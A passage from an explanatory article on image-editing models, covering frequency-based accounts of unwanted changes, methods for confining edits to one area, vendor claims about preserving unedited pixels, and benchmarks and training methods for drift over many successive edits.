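The no-op results don't seem to be peculiar to that one instruction, although people rarely ask an editor to do nothing and a model may handle such a request badly. The pictures changed about as much in a second test, where the requests alternated between an edit and its reverse. After ten rounds, FLUX.2's SSIM on the same photographs was 0.67, lower than in the no-op test, though some of that difference may come from edits that the model didn't reverse completely.

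### Fine detail or overall tone?

The no-op test shows that editors introduce errors, but not what kind. Researchers have proposed two competing accounts of these errors, both based on spatial frequency. Low frequencies are the parts of a picture that change gradually, such as the overall colour and brightness of the kitchen wall, while high frequencies are those that change abruptly, such as the lines between tiles or the numerals on the clock.

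Liao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *FreqEdit*, attribute these unwanted changes to the loss of high-frequency (fine) detail. They found that FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image stayed reliable for about five edits in a row, after which bodies became deformed, edges looked too sharp and skin lost its texture. To test this explanation, they altered the fine detail of the source image once, before any editing, with a filter that either exaggerated the edges or smoothed away the texture. With either filter, deformation appeared as early as the third edit. They argue that fine detail helps the model preserve the features of a particular person, and that without it the model produces what was common in its training data, such as faces seen from the front and of average size.

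The experiment shows that damaged detail makes later edits worse, but not that lost detail is the main problem in unfiltered pictures. One of the filters strengthened edges instead of removing them, so the model may have reacted more to an unusual-looking input than to missing information. Neither filter tests the effect of a shift in overall colour.

Wang and colleagues blame low frequencies instead. They separated the change made by the generator from the change made by the autoencoder. If $z$ is the latent at the start of a no-op round, $G(z)$ is the latent that the generator returns, and $\Phi(z)$ is that latent after the autoencoder has turned it into pixels and back, then

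$$\Phi(z) - z = [G(z) - z] + [\Phi(z) - G(z)]$$

The first bracket is the generator's contribution and the second is the autoencoder's. The two were tested separately, with ten rounds in which the generator's latent went straight back into the generator and ten rounds with the autoencoder alone. In FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3, the generator caused more of the low-frequency change and the autoencoder more of the high-frequency change. Sometimes the autoencoder even kept the colours steadier.

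Their remedy keeps the average and spread of the latent's low frequencies close to those of earlier rounds. They also tried correcting only the high frequencies. Averaging their results for FLUX.2 over all six groups of pictures gives the following after ten no-op rounds:

| Method | Pixel difference | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal editing | 0.138 | 0.455 | 0.735 |
| Without the autoencoder between rounds | 0.105 | 0.323 | 0.813 |
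| Same, with high frequencies corrected | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.822 |
| Same, with low frequencies corrected | 0.073 | 0.262 | 0.843 |

With the autoencoder left out, correcting the low frequencies helps more than correcting the high ones, which supports the diagnosis that the generator's errors are mainly low-frequency. But on LPIPS and SSIM, leaving out the autoencoder improved the results more than the low-frequency correction that followed. So the autoencoder seems to matter more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe its effect as a comparatively stable bias.

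The two diagnoses conflict about the main cause, but their results are compatible. An editing model can lose fine detail, mostly in the autoencoder, while its generator gradually shifts the colours and tone. Liao and colleagues judged real edits, often of people, where a deformed face is the most noticeable failure. The no-op test measures the average pixel difference from the original picture, which increases greatly when the colour changes slightly across the whole picture.

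Each group also tried correcting the frequencies the other had focused on, with poor results. When Liao and colleagues added the source image's low frequencies back during drawing, the requested edits failed and the deformation remained. This isn't strong evidence against the low-frequency diagnosis, because they added back the source image's layout and colours, which works directly against many edits. The later method adjusts only averages and spreads.

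Zhao and colleagues later compared both remedies on 100 series of ten edits. They counted a series as successful after five edits if GPT-4o judged that each edit had followed the request and kept the picture consistent. A series had collapsed if two edits in a row looked visibly degraded:

| Editor | Remedy | Successful after 5 edits | Collapsed by 10 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | None | 43% | 55% |
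| | High-frequency | 22% | 54% |
| | Low-frequency | 46% | 36% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | None | 57% | 61% |
| | High-frequency | 41% | 73% |
| | Low-frequency | 70% | 33% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | None | 52% | 25% |
| | High-frequency | 19% | 54% |
| | Low-frequency | 51% | 24% |

The low-frequency remedy did better on all three editors, although it made almost no difference to FLUX.2. It also lowered Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's early success rate, which after three edits was 84 percent with the remedy and 98 percent without it. In one example, it weakened a requested change of colour temperature, as might be expected from a method that holds the overall tone steady.

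The high-frequency remedy mostly made things worse, but this test didn't suit it well. Four of the ten edits in each series changed the whole picture, and Liao and colleagues had warned that their method may work less well when an edit covers a large area. They had also tuned it separately for each of the two older models they used. The comparison is better evidence about which remedy to choose than about which diagnosis is right.

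Zhao and colleagues favour another explanation, that editors train on clean source images but then work from their own flawed results. That could explain why errors grow over a series of edits, and why both filters in *FreqEdit* did harm. It doesn't explain the first error, which the model makes while working from a clean picture.

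## How can an edit be confined to one area?

An editor that redraws the whole picture can change any part of it, so developers have looked for ways to preserve everything outside the area being edited. The loosest methods only start the new picture close to the source image, while the strictest restore the original pixels outside that area.

### Adding noise and redrawing

SDEdit, a method from 2021, works with an ordinary image generator that hasn't been trained for editing. It mixes the source image with noise, and the generator then removes the noise, guided by a description of the picture the user wants. The user picks a starting point $s$ between 0 and 1, which sets the source image's share of the mixture, as $t$ does in flow matching. The sampler runs only the steps between $s$ and 1. SDEdit used the arithmetic of older diffusion models, but the procedure is the same. Suppose one number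 in the source latent is 1.2 and the corresponding noise value is −0.4. At $s=0.8$ the mixture is 0.88, which is still close to the source, and a 50-step sampler has ten steps left to change it. At $s=0.3$ the mixture is 0.08, and 35 steps remain.

Because the layout settles early, a start at 0.8 can change the cupboards' wood grain but not the clock's size. Shrinking the clock takes more noise, which lets the kettle and the tiles change too. No setting can limit the change to the clock, because the noise is added to the whole picture.

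Many open tools still offer this method as "image-to-image", with a slider for the amount of noise. It works much better for changes to the whole picture, such as turning a rough sketch into a painting, than for local edits.

### Reusing attention, and turning photographs back into noise

Prompt-to-Prompt, from 2022, is the method that Brooks and colleagues used to make matching pairs of training pictures. It relies on the attention weights between positions in the picture and words in the prompt. Each position $i$ receives a weighted sum of the information $v_j$ carried by the words:

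$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

The system draws a picture from the original prompt and saves the weights $w_{ij}$. It then draws again from the same noise with an edited prompt, and for some of the steps it uses the saved weights with the new words' $v_j$. If "clock" had a weight of 0.7 for a patch of wall, and "calendar" replaces "clock" in the prompt, then "calendar" has a weight of 0.7 for that patch in those steps. The calendar appears where the clock was, and the kitchen around it looks much the same.

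This works well for replacing an object but badly for resizing one, because the saved weights hold the clock to its old outline. Using them for fewer steps lets the clock change shape, but it lets everything else change shape too. Colours and textures can change even where the layout stays the same.

Prompt-to-Prompt also needs the starting noise and the saved weights of the first picture, which a photograph doesn't have. Inversion supplies them by running the sampler backwards, from the picture to the noise. A normal step of size $h$ is

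$$x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v(x_t, t)$$

To undo this step exactly, the system would need the velocity at $x_t$, but it hasn't found $x_t$ yet, so it uses the slightly different velocity at $x_{t+h}$. If the two velocities differ by 0.1, a step of 0.02 introduces an error of 0.002. Fifty such errors in the same direction add up to 0.1, and the redrawn photograph no longer quite matches the original, even before any edit. Guidance usually makes the mismatch worse because it enlarges the differences between the network's estimates. Null-text inversion, also from 2022, reduces the error by adjusting the blank text input until the redrawn picture matches the photograph, but it must repeat this for every picture.

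Current editing models mostly avoid inversion by taking the source image as an input. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one that places the source image and the new picture in a single sequence, much as Qwen-Image-Edit does. As the no-op tests showed, this doesn't fully protect the rest of the picture.

### Blending with a mask

Masked blending is the first of these methods to fix part of the picture outright. Blended Diffusion introduced it for pixels in 2021, and Blended Latent Diffusion adapted it to latents in 2022. The user marks an area, and the system shrinks this mask to the size of the latent, with $m=1$ where the picture may change and $m=0$ elsewhere. After every step, it combines two latents:

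$$x_t = m \odot x_t^{\text{new}} + (1-m) \odot x_t^{\text{src}}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying position by position, $x_t^{\text{new}}$ is what the generator has drawn so far, and $x_t^{\text{src}}$ is the source image with the same amount of noise mixed in. Suppose a position on the kettle, outside the mask, has a source value of 1.2 and noise of −0.4. Halfway through, its value in $x_t^{\text{src}}$ is 0.40. If the generator has moved it to 0.55, the blend sets it back to 0.40. A position inside the mask would stay at 0.55.

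Blending at every step gives the generator the real surroundings, so it can continue the lines of the tiles into the masked area. If the system pasted in the old surroundings only at the end, the new patch of wall might look fine by itself but not line up with the tiles around it.

When $t$ reaches 1, the latent outside the mask equals the source latent exactly, but the decoded pixels still differ slightly from the original because of the autoencoder's errors. The decoder also uses neighbouring positions, so a change inside the mask can slightly affect pixels just outside it. To keep the pixels outside the mask exact, the system has to blend the decoded image with the original file. This can leave a visible seam where the decoded patch is slightly lighter or darker than the area around it. A soft-edged mask hides the seam by mixing old and new pixels along the border.

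The latent's grid also limits how closely the system can follow an outline. If each grid position covers 8 by 8 pixels, a clock 80 pixels wide that doesn't line up with the grid touches eleven columns, so an area 88 pixels wide can change. If each position covers 16 by 16 pixels, as in Qwen-Image-2.0, the clock can touch six columns, or 96 pixels. The difference matters only if something detailed is right beside the clock.

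Many inpainting models receive the picture with the masked part blanked out. This works well for removing objects, because nothing of the old object is left to copy. *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill* (Swift and Chattopadhyay, 2024) reports that Adobe's tool, in which a Photoshop user selects an area and types a prompt or leaves it empty, was popular for such removals. But if the user wants to make a clock smaller, a model that receives only the blanked-out picture can't reproduce the same clock and has to generate a new one. An editor that receives both the mask and the whole source image doesn't have this problem.

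### Removing a lit lamp

Suppose a lit lamp, about 60 pixels wide and 120 tall, stands on the kitchen counter. Its warm light falls on a patch of wall 400 pixels across, which includes the clock and a row of mugs on hooks. The user wants to remove the lamp.

A tight mask follows the outline of the lamp. The system removes the lamp and fills the gap with wall, but everything outside the mask stays the same, including the yellow glow and the lamp's reflection in the kettle, so the wall has a pool of light with no source. The generator has to match the gap to its surroundings, so it draws brightly lit wall there. It may even draw another lamp, because a lamp is the most likely object in the middle of such a glow.

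A wide mask covers the whole glow, about 126,000 pixels, or at least seventeen times the area of the lamp. The generator can now darken the wall, but it also redraws the mugs and the clock, whose numerals may change. The reflection in the kettle is still outside the mask.

Adjusting the mask's outline doesn't solve this. With the lamp gone, the clock should lose its yellow tint but keep its shape and numerals, and a mask can only allow or forbid changes to an area, not limit them to color. The user could instead ask an instruction-based editor to remove the lamp and its light without a mask, but then there would be no guarantee that the rest of the kitchen stays the same.

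### What a mask doesn't settle

If a user asks a model to "make the clock smaller", a mask brushed over the clock can stop the model from also shrinking a plate on the shelf or redrawing the tiles. But the model can still get the edit wrong inside the mask by removing the clock, replacing it with a calendar or shrinking it to the size of a coin.

A mask can be too small for the requested edit. If the edit enlarges a clock, for example, a mask drawn tightly around the existing clock would cut off the larger one. Moving the clock requires a mask that covers both the old place and the new one.

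Masks are most useful when the target is hard to identify in words. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), from the model's developer, Black Forest Labs, includes an example with rows of identical pale blue seats. The user masks one seat and types "Make the seat bright yellow", without having to count rows. In another example, the mask covers a hiker's hat and jacket, so the user doesn't have to describe where they are, but the prompt still takes 35 words to describe the new clothes, including the taped seams and the overcast light they should match.

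Some products treat the mask as part of the request. OpenAI's developer guide describes masking with GPT Image models as "entirely prompt-based" and says the model may not follow the mask's exact shape.

OpenAI also lets developers send markup, a transparent layer with circles or sketches over the source image. In the guide's example, a red circle surrounds a striped vase in a kitchen that should become cobalt blue. The user also has to ask in the prompt for the model to keep the vase's shape and the rest of the kitchen the same, and to remove the circle from the finished photo. The circle identifies the vase but doesn't prevent the model from changing other parts of the image.

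### Putting back pixels that barely changed

Pixel restoration doesn't need a mask from the user. Emu Edit, an editing model that Meta presented in 2023, used a version of it between successive edits. After the model has drawn the new picture, the system measures how much each pixel differs from the source image and averages this difference over the neighbouring pixels. It then restores the original wherever the average is small:

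$$y_p = \begin{cases} s_p & \text{if } \bar d_p < \alpha \\ r_p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $s_p$ is the source pixel, $r_p$ is the redrawn pixel, $\bar d_p$ is the averaged difference, and $\alpha$ is the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 10 out of 255. A tile that the autoencoder shifted by 3 is below the threshold, so it returns to exactly what it was. The ring of wall where the clock used to be might differ by 90, so the edit stays. Restoring the small changes removes most of the autoencoder's damage, which is particularly useful over a series of edits.

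The method goes wrong when a correct change is small or an incorrect one is large. If the big clock's soft shadow was only 7 levels darker than the wall, the system restores the shadow, and the small clock hangs inside it. The lamp's glow was strong near the middle and faded outwards, so the system accepts the darker wall in the middle but restores the original wall where the glow was faint, which leaves a pale yellow ring with a slight edge. If the generator has given the tiles a bold new pattern, most of the differences exceed the threshold and the new pattern remains.

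A higher threshold preserves more of the source image but also removes more of the subtle changes an edit needs. No threshold can separate requested changes from unrequested ones, because it filters changes only by size.

The technique has reached commercial services. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), Black Forest Labs' October announcement of a smaller, openly downloadable FLUX model, says the company's paid service applies "pixel restoration, which preserves unedited regions of an image exactly". This protects only the regions that the service treats as unedited. The company lists the feature under the service rather than the download, so people who run the model on their own computers may have to add the step themselves.

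### Cropping, editing and pasting back

In their examples, Hong and colleagues edited small objects on cut-outs. Ideogram's *The Precise Edit Upgrade* describes a product that uses the same workaround. A developer gives the coordinates of a rectangle, called the "context window", within the picture. The rectangle can be up to about 2,000 pixels a side, and the picture up to about 8,000. The model edits only the rectangle, at its original resolution, and the system puts the result back in place. Ideogram says that every pixel outside the window "returns exactly as sent".

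One of its examples changes a pale blue handbag to burgundy in a fashion photograph of 4,016 by 6,016 pixels. Only a window of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 4 percent of the photograph, passes through the autoencoder and the generator.

Working at the original resolution also preserves detail inside the window. Without a window, Ideogram says, the system has to scale a 4K picture down before editing it, and the result comes back at 2K. Letters 16 pixels tall would shrink to 8, small enough for an autoencoder to damage. In Ideogram's example, the lettering on the label of a workman's cap stays garbled when the model edits the whole picture but comes out clean when it edits the window. The request included a photograph of the real cap, so the model didn't have to guess the lettering.

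The model can redraw anything inside the rectangular window unless something else narrows the area further. In the handbag example, Ideogram sent a mask as well as a window. A tight window may also leave out parts of the picture the model needs, such as the kitchen window that lets in the light or a second clock in the same style.

Ideogram promises "no seam and no color mismatch", and says cropping by hand often leaves both. That seems achievable for a handbag, but for the lamp it depends on where the edge of the window falls. If the edge runs through the glow, the wall outside the window has to stay yellow because those pixels can't change. The wall just inside can either stay yellow too, which leaves part of the glow, or lose the tint, which makes a seam. Only a window large enough to hold the whole glow avoids both problems.

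### Splitting the picture into layers

Designers have long kept the parts of a picture on separate layers, so that they can move one without touching the others. A finished photograph has no layers, but a system can try to create them. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *I2E*, do this before any editing starts:

1. A vision-language model decides which objects matter for the request. Two other models locate them and trace their outlines.
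2. An inpainting model completes whatever is hidden. If a mug covers part of the kettle, it draws the missing part, so that each object becomes a complete cut-out on a transparent layer.
3. Another model, OmniEraser, removes all these objects from the picture and repairs the background.
4. The system works out which layers go in front, first from visible overlaps and then from estimates of distance. If the mug overlaps the kettle and the kettle overlaps the bread bin, the mug must also be in front of the bin, even if the two don't touch.

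A language model then translates the request into a list of simple actions, such as REMOVE, MOVE, RESIZE or INSERT. "Make the clock smaller" might become "RESIZE the clock by a factor of 0.67". The system shrinks the clock's layer, including the numerals, and the repaired wall shows around it.

The system shrinks the existing clock instead of drawing a new one, which avoids a likely cause of the missing clock. The clock could still vanish if the language model returned REMOVE, or look ragged if the outline was poor.

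Yu and colleagues tested I2E on requests that often combine several edits, such as removing one object and moving another. They used 100 pairs of pictures and requests, and Qwen3-VL judged whether the edits followed the instructions. The LPIPS scores here cover only the areas that should have stayed the same:

| Editor | Change in unedited areas (LPIPS) | Instruction followed (of 1) | Steps completed (of 1) |
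|---|---|---|---|
| I2E | 0.075 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| ICEdit | 0.078 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| IEAP | 0.153 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

I2E followed the requests much better than the other systems did. The judge and I2E's planner are both Qwen models, so the judge could have favored I2E, but thirty volunteers also preferred its results. They rated results from 0 to 10 without knowing which system had made them, and gave I2E an average of 7.4, compared with 4.4 for the runner-up.

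I2E disturbed the unedited areas about twice as much as Step1X-Edit, an ordinary editor that redraws everything, even though Yu and colleagues write that working with separate objects effectively eliminates interference in irrelevant regions. They blame the model that repairs the background, and their own test supports this. Without the repair, the LPIPS score improved to 0.035, but the score for following instructions fell to 0.34, so part of the improvement came from doing less of the requested editing. Putting the background on a separate layer doesn't protect it if a generator then redraws it.

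The advantage was also smaller on simpler requests. On MagicBrush, an older test set, Step1X-Edit followed instructions better than I2E, scoring 0.86 to I2E's 0.79. Yu and colleagues measured only openly available editors, and they used sample pictures to compare I2E with commercial ones.

Layers don't handle light well either. OmniEraser's developers trained it on pairs of video frames to remove objects together with their effects, so it might produce a wall without the lamp's glow. But if the kettle has its own layer, it keeps the lamp's reflection, because the system cut the kettle out of the original picture. The smaller clock, on the other hand, may come back without a shadow if OmniEraser removes the shadow along with the original clock. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the system struggles with glass, water and complex lighting.

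I2E also makes changes that the user didn't request when its physics rules require them. In one example, the user asks to remove a pumpkin with a crow sitting on it. I2E lowers the crow to the ground, while Step1X-Edit leaves it floating. An editor should make this kind of change without being asked. But the rules given to the language model define an object as supported only if it is above another object and touching it. A clock on a wall touches the wall but isn't above it, so a model that applied the rule literally would move the clock to the floor.

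Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Layered, from December 2025, uses a single trained model to split a picture into several transparent layers. A user can then edit one layer without changing the others. The parts of the background that were hidden behind objects are still guesses.

### What the makers of current products promise

Several companies now advertise local edits that leave the rest of the picture alone. These are their own descriptions:

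| Product | How the user marks the area | What the company says about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image | Boxes | It "stays exactly where it was" |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein, paid service | Boxes | Pixel restoration preserves unedited regions exactly |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | Mask or boxes | Everything outside the mask stays intact |
| Ideogram 4.5, Precise Edit | Window, with or without a mask | Every pixel outside the window returns as sent |
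| Ideogram 4.6 | Optional mask | Edits leave the rest of the image untouched |
| GPT Image 2.5 | Mask or markup | The model may not follow the mask's exact shape |
| Imagen 3 | Mask | Changes happen only in the masked area |

The claims differ in strength. The claim for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* covers only the position of objects, so a kettle could change colour without violating it. Ideogram's claim covers pixel values outside the window, so a developer can test it by subtracting the source image from the result and checking that every pixel there is zero. Google makes a similarly strict claim for Imagen 3, an older model.

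Ideogram also cites a ranking by the evaluation company Rapidata, in which Ideogram 4.6, released on 19 November, came first for edits made in several steps. It scored 1,892, ahead of Ideogram 4.5 at 1,866 and FLUX 3 Image at 1,697. The stated margins are about 30 points each way, so the two Ideogram models are too close to rank reliably, but FLUX 3 Image is clearly behind. FLUX 3.1 Image, which added masks, came out two weeks after Ideogram 4.6.

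## What happens when edits are applied one after another?

People often want several changes to a picture. After the clock, someone may want the door painted green, then a lamp on the counter, then the bread bin gone. Researchers call this multi-turn editing. Each edit starts from the previous result, so the model's unrequested changes carry over along with the requested ones. Drift is the unrequested change that builds up over the series.

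A long series of edits can fail even without drift. If each edit has a 95 percent chance of success, ten in a row will all succeed about 60 percent of the time. If each has a 90 percent chance, that falls to about 35 percent. Drift can reduce the odds further by making later edits less likely to succeed.

### How small errors add up

Take one colour value on the kitchen wall, and let $e_k$ be the error that edit number $k$ adds to it. After $n$ edits, the total error is

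$$D_n = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$$

If the errors are random, independent and as likely to brighten the wall as to darken it, many of them cancel. Their variances add up, so with a typical error of $\sigma$ per edit, the typical total is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If every edit instead brightens the wall by the same amount $b$, nothing cancels and the total is $nb$. With both kinds of error, the typical total is

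$$\sqrt{n\sigma^2 + n^2b^2}$$

Here are the totals for an invented editor with a random error of 3 levels out of 255 and a constant bias of 1:

| Edits | Random error | Bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 12.7 |
| 25 | 15 | 25 | 29.2 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 104.4 |

After one edit, the bias $b$ is a third of the random error $\sigma$, too small to notice. The accumulated bias equals the accumulated random error after $(\sigma/b)^2$ edits, which is nine here, and by the hundredth edit it accounts for nearly all the error. A test of single edits can therefore miss the main source of error in a long series.

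By the triangle inequality, the total error after several edits can't exceed the sum of the sizes of the individual errors. But it can be much smaller, since an edit that darkens a wall by 3 levels cancels one that brightened it by 3. So an editor that makes an error every time won't necessarily drift further from the original. Yu and colleagues argue that the autoencoder and attention make a lossless local edit impossible for an editor that redraws the whole picture. That is a good reason to expect some damage from every edit, but whether the damage grows has to be measured. In their test of four edits in a row, it grew steadily for the ordinary editors, while their layer-based system, I2E, kept colour saturation and pixel differences nearly constant.

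An editor can also amplify or repair the errors already in the picture. If each edit multiplies the existing error by $a$ and then adds a new error $b$, the total is

$$D_n = a\,D_{n-1} + b$$

With $b=1$, the error after ten edits is about 4.5 if $a$ is 0.8, exactly 10 if $a$ is 1, and about 26 if $a$ is 1.2. The error levels off if each edit repairs a little of the old damage, but it soon ruins the picture if each edit exaggerates that damage.

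### Clean pictures in training, flawed ones in use

Editors are likely to exaggerate flaws over successive edits because they train on clean source images but then work on their own flawed results. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For example, an editor may treat faint speckles from a previous edit as real texture and draw them more strongly.

*EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 image-editing models on three edits in a row to each of 572 real pictures. An object detector and a vision-language model each did part of the checking, much as in MICE-Bench. Their combined results matched human raters' judgments on 81 percent of edits, compared with 75 percent for the vision-language model alone. The raters agreed with one another on about 86 percent.

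If later edits were as likely to succeed as the first, the share of series with three successes would be the first success rate cubed. The table compares that expected share with the measured one:

| Editor | First edit | All three, expected | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 76% | 44% | 42% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 73% | 39% | 38% |
| Nano Banana | 71% | 35% | 35% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Max | 69% | 34% | 32% |
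| Qwen-Image-Edit | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Step1X-Edit | 62% | 24% | 18% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Dev | 60% | 22% | 17% |

The first four, all commercial editors, failed about as often as they would on three unrelated edits. The open models failed more often than that, especially Qwen-Image-Edit, which had matched GPT-Image-1 at the start. Chen and colleagues suspect that exposure bias is the cause.

An editor that follows instructions reliably can still drift. GPT-Image-1 scored 76 out of 100 for preserving objects and backgrounds after three edits, while Nano Banana scored 89. A later version of *EdiVal-Agent*, from 2026, covers 16 editors and reports that GPT-Image-1.5 is clearly better than GPT-Image-1 at preserving objects and backgrounds, and that Qwen-Image-Edit still gets much worse after the first edit.

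One way to avoid exposure bias is to put all the changes into a single request, such as "make the clock smaller, paint the door green and put a lamp on the counter". The picture then goes through the model only once, but the model has to make all the changes correctly at once. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that Nano Banana carried out more of the requests when they came one at a time, while Qwen-Image-Edit did better with one combined request. This fits the earlier finding that splitting long requests into successive edits hardly helped a later version of Qwen's editor. Combining requests only works if the user knows all the changes in advance, and people often decide on the next change after seeing the last one.

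### Ten edits in a row

Zhao and colleagues compared remedies for drift on LME-Bench, a benchmark of 100 series of edits released in September 2026. Each series starts from a generated picture and mixes local edits with changes to the whole picture. In one series, the editor repaints a dog in a room as an oil painting, paints the wall sage green and redraws everything as anime. It then adds a ball, cools the colours, makes the dog lie down and turns the picture black and white. Finally, it lays a marble floor, adds a plant and removes the ball.

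The editor receives only its previous result each time, never the original. An edit succeeds if GPT-4o gives it at least 7 out of 10 both for following the request and for consistency with the picture before it. The table gives the share of series in which every edit had succeeded so far, including results for three open models after a training method called MT-OPSD:

| Editor | After 3 edits | After 8 edits | After 10 edits |
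|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 97% | 91% |
| Nano Banana | 67% | 63% | 56% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 82% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 98% | 8% | 3% |
| with MT-OPSD | 100% | 63% | 44% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 95% | 28% | 15% |
| with MT-OPSD | 98% | 64% | 52% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 92% | 29% | 12% |
| with MT-OPSD | 95% | 57% | 38% |

Drift made Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 much less reliable later in a series. Judging from its figures, it succeeded at each of the first three edits more than 99 percent of the time, but at each of the next five only about 61 percent of the time. If the early rate had lasted, about 93 percent of its series would have had no failures. GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro had little trouble with the later requests, so those requests weren't much harder in themselves.

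A low final figure doesn't always indicate drift. The original Nano Banana lost a third of its series in the first three edits, but then succeeded on nearly 98 percent of the rest, and none of its series collapsed into visible damage. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of its failures to edits of the whole picture, which mostly came early.

The newer commercial editors score nearly perfectly here, but it is too early to call drift solved. *MTEdit* (2026) reports that most of the editors in its eight-edit tests, including closed commercial ones, accumulated visible flaws, for example in the sky. After every edit, its own editor did better than the model it was built on, an improvement that *MTEdit* attributes to high-quality training data for series of edits.

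### Training an editor on its own mistakes

Such data is scarce, so MT-OPSD does not use it. It needs about 2,000 pictures with one instruction each, and no examples of the finished edits. The editor first damages a clean picture by carrying out the no-op instruction several times in a row, so nearly all the damage comes from its own errors.

Training then alternates between two exercises. In the editing exercise, two copies of the model receive the same instruction $c$, such as "make the clock smaller". The teacher, a frozen copy, also receives the clean picture $I$. The student, the copy in training, receives the damaged version $\tilde I$. Training reduces the difference between their velocities:

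$$\left\lVert v_{\text{student}}(x_t, t, \tilde I, c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_t, t, I, c) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a noisy latent that the student reaches while generating an image. Given the damaged kitchen, the student learns to match the output the teacher would produce given the clean one.

In the other exercise, the student has to reproduce the damaged picture exactly. This is meant to keep $a$ at 1 in the earlier formula, so that old errors at least don't grow. Zhao and colleagues found it too difficult to train the student to restore the clean picture instead, because it would have to undo several rounds of errors at once.

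Training starts with two rounds of damage and adds another whenever the average drift has stayed below 9 or 10 levels out of 255 for long enough, usually stopping at about four rounds. Occasionally, a student model that does better than the teacher model on a separate set of series replaces it.

All three open models improved a great deal, as the table shows, and no more than 4 percent of their series collapsed. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511:

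- Without the editing exercise, no series succeeded through the tenth edit. The model had practised leaving pictures alone and became worse at changing them.
- Without the copying exercise, 49 percent succeeded, slightly more than with the full method, but the model over-edited. In one series, a chef gradually turned into a different person. On a separate test, the success rate for a first edit fell from 98 to 85 percent.
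- When the student learned from finished pictures drawn by the teacher, instead of matching the teacher's velocities at points it had reached itself, only 3 percent succeeded, the same as with no training at all.

The last result complicates the explanation based on exposure bias. That student was also trained on flawed pictures, so such training isn't enough by itself, and the kind of correction the student receives matters too.

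For local edits, Emu Edit's much simpler method of restoring pixels that barely changed can do nearly as well as MT-OPSD, without any training. On a test of five mostly local edits in a row, pixel restoration raised Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's success rate from 24 to 49 percent, while MT-OPSD raised it to 51 percent. On LME-Bench, pixel restoration reached only 13 percent, since an edit of the whole picture leaves few pixels to restore.

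### A second benchmark, and a stricter judge

In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) criticize LME-Bench for starting every series with a change to the whole picture. Once the kitchen has been turned into an oil painting, nothing in it should look exactly as it did, so a comparison with the original can't separate drift from the requested change. LME-Bench does compare each picture with the previous one, but a bias of one level per edit would be far too small for a judge to notice in that comparison.

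Their own benchmark, EdiVal-10, extends the one by Chen and colleagues to 252 series of ten local edits on real photographs. Where possible, they set aside one or two objects in each series that no instruction mentions, so any change to those objects is an error. The model judge, Gemma-4-31B, compares only the final picture with the original.

Dorfman and colleagues also ran LME-Bench again with Gemma as the judge. FLUX.2-klein-base with MT-OPSD training succeeded in 10 percent of series, down from 38 percent with the earlier judge, compared with 9 percent without the training. The training still reduced visible collapse from 47 to 16 percent of series, but much of the reported gain in completed series depends on which model is the judge.

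A version of FLUX.2 Klein distilled to draw in four steps, with no training against drift, completed 49 percent of the series in the same test. Using that version instead of the undistilled one made a much bigger difference than MT-OPSD did.

ACEdit starts from this four-step version and, like MT-OPSD, trains the editor on its own results. The editor makes ten different edits in a row instead of repeating the no-op instruction. Deciding what each result should have looked like is difficult because an edit can have many correct outcomes and the editor's picture soon differs from any prepared example.

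The teacher therefore receives the original picture and all the instructions so far, as if they were one request. After the third edit of the kitchen, it would have the untouched photograph and the requests for a smaller clock, a green door and a lamp. It never uses the student's earlier results as its source, so it isn't steered toward preserving their flaws. A third network learns what the student's results currently look like. The difference between that network's estimates and the teacher's shows how to adjust the student. Training used 96 generated pictures and took about four and a half hours on a single processor.

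These are the results after ten edits on EdiVal-10. The judge's scores run from 1 to 5, and a lower LPIPS score means less change in the background:

| Editor | Image quality | Consistency | Background (LPIPS) | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.531 | 3.10 |
| with MT-OPSD | 1.95 | 1.29 | 0.455 | 3.16 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, four steps | 2.73 | 3.03 | 0.351 | 3.31 |
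| with pixel restoration | 2.90 | 3.32 | 0.264 | 3.29 |
| with ACEdit | 3.19 | 3.85 | 0.254 | 3.38 |

ACEdit's average quality score of 3.19 is better than it looks, because the judge gave the untouched photographs only 3.57. Pixel restoration again came close, with a background score only slightly worse than ACEdit's, but it can leave marks. After ten removals from a picture of a garage, it left pale, blocky patches on the wall, while ACEdit kept the wall clean.

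The comparison with MT-OPSD isn't quite fair, because MT-OPSD's editor worked on 512×512-pixel pictures, which Dorfman and colleagues then enlarged. ACEdit also had the advantage of being trained on series of ten local edits, the same format as the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues had a similar advantage on LME-Bench, where they used GPT-4o both to choose between versions of their model and to judge the results.

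### Keeping the original or keeping the edits

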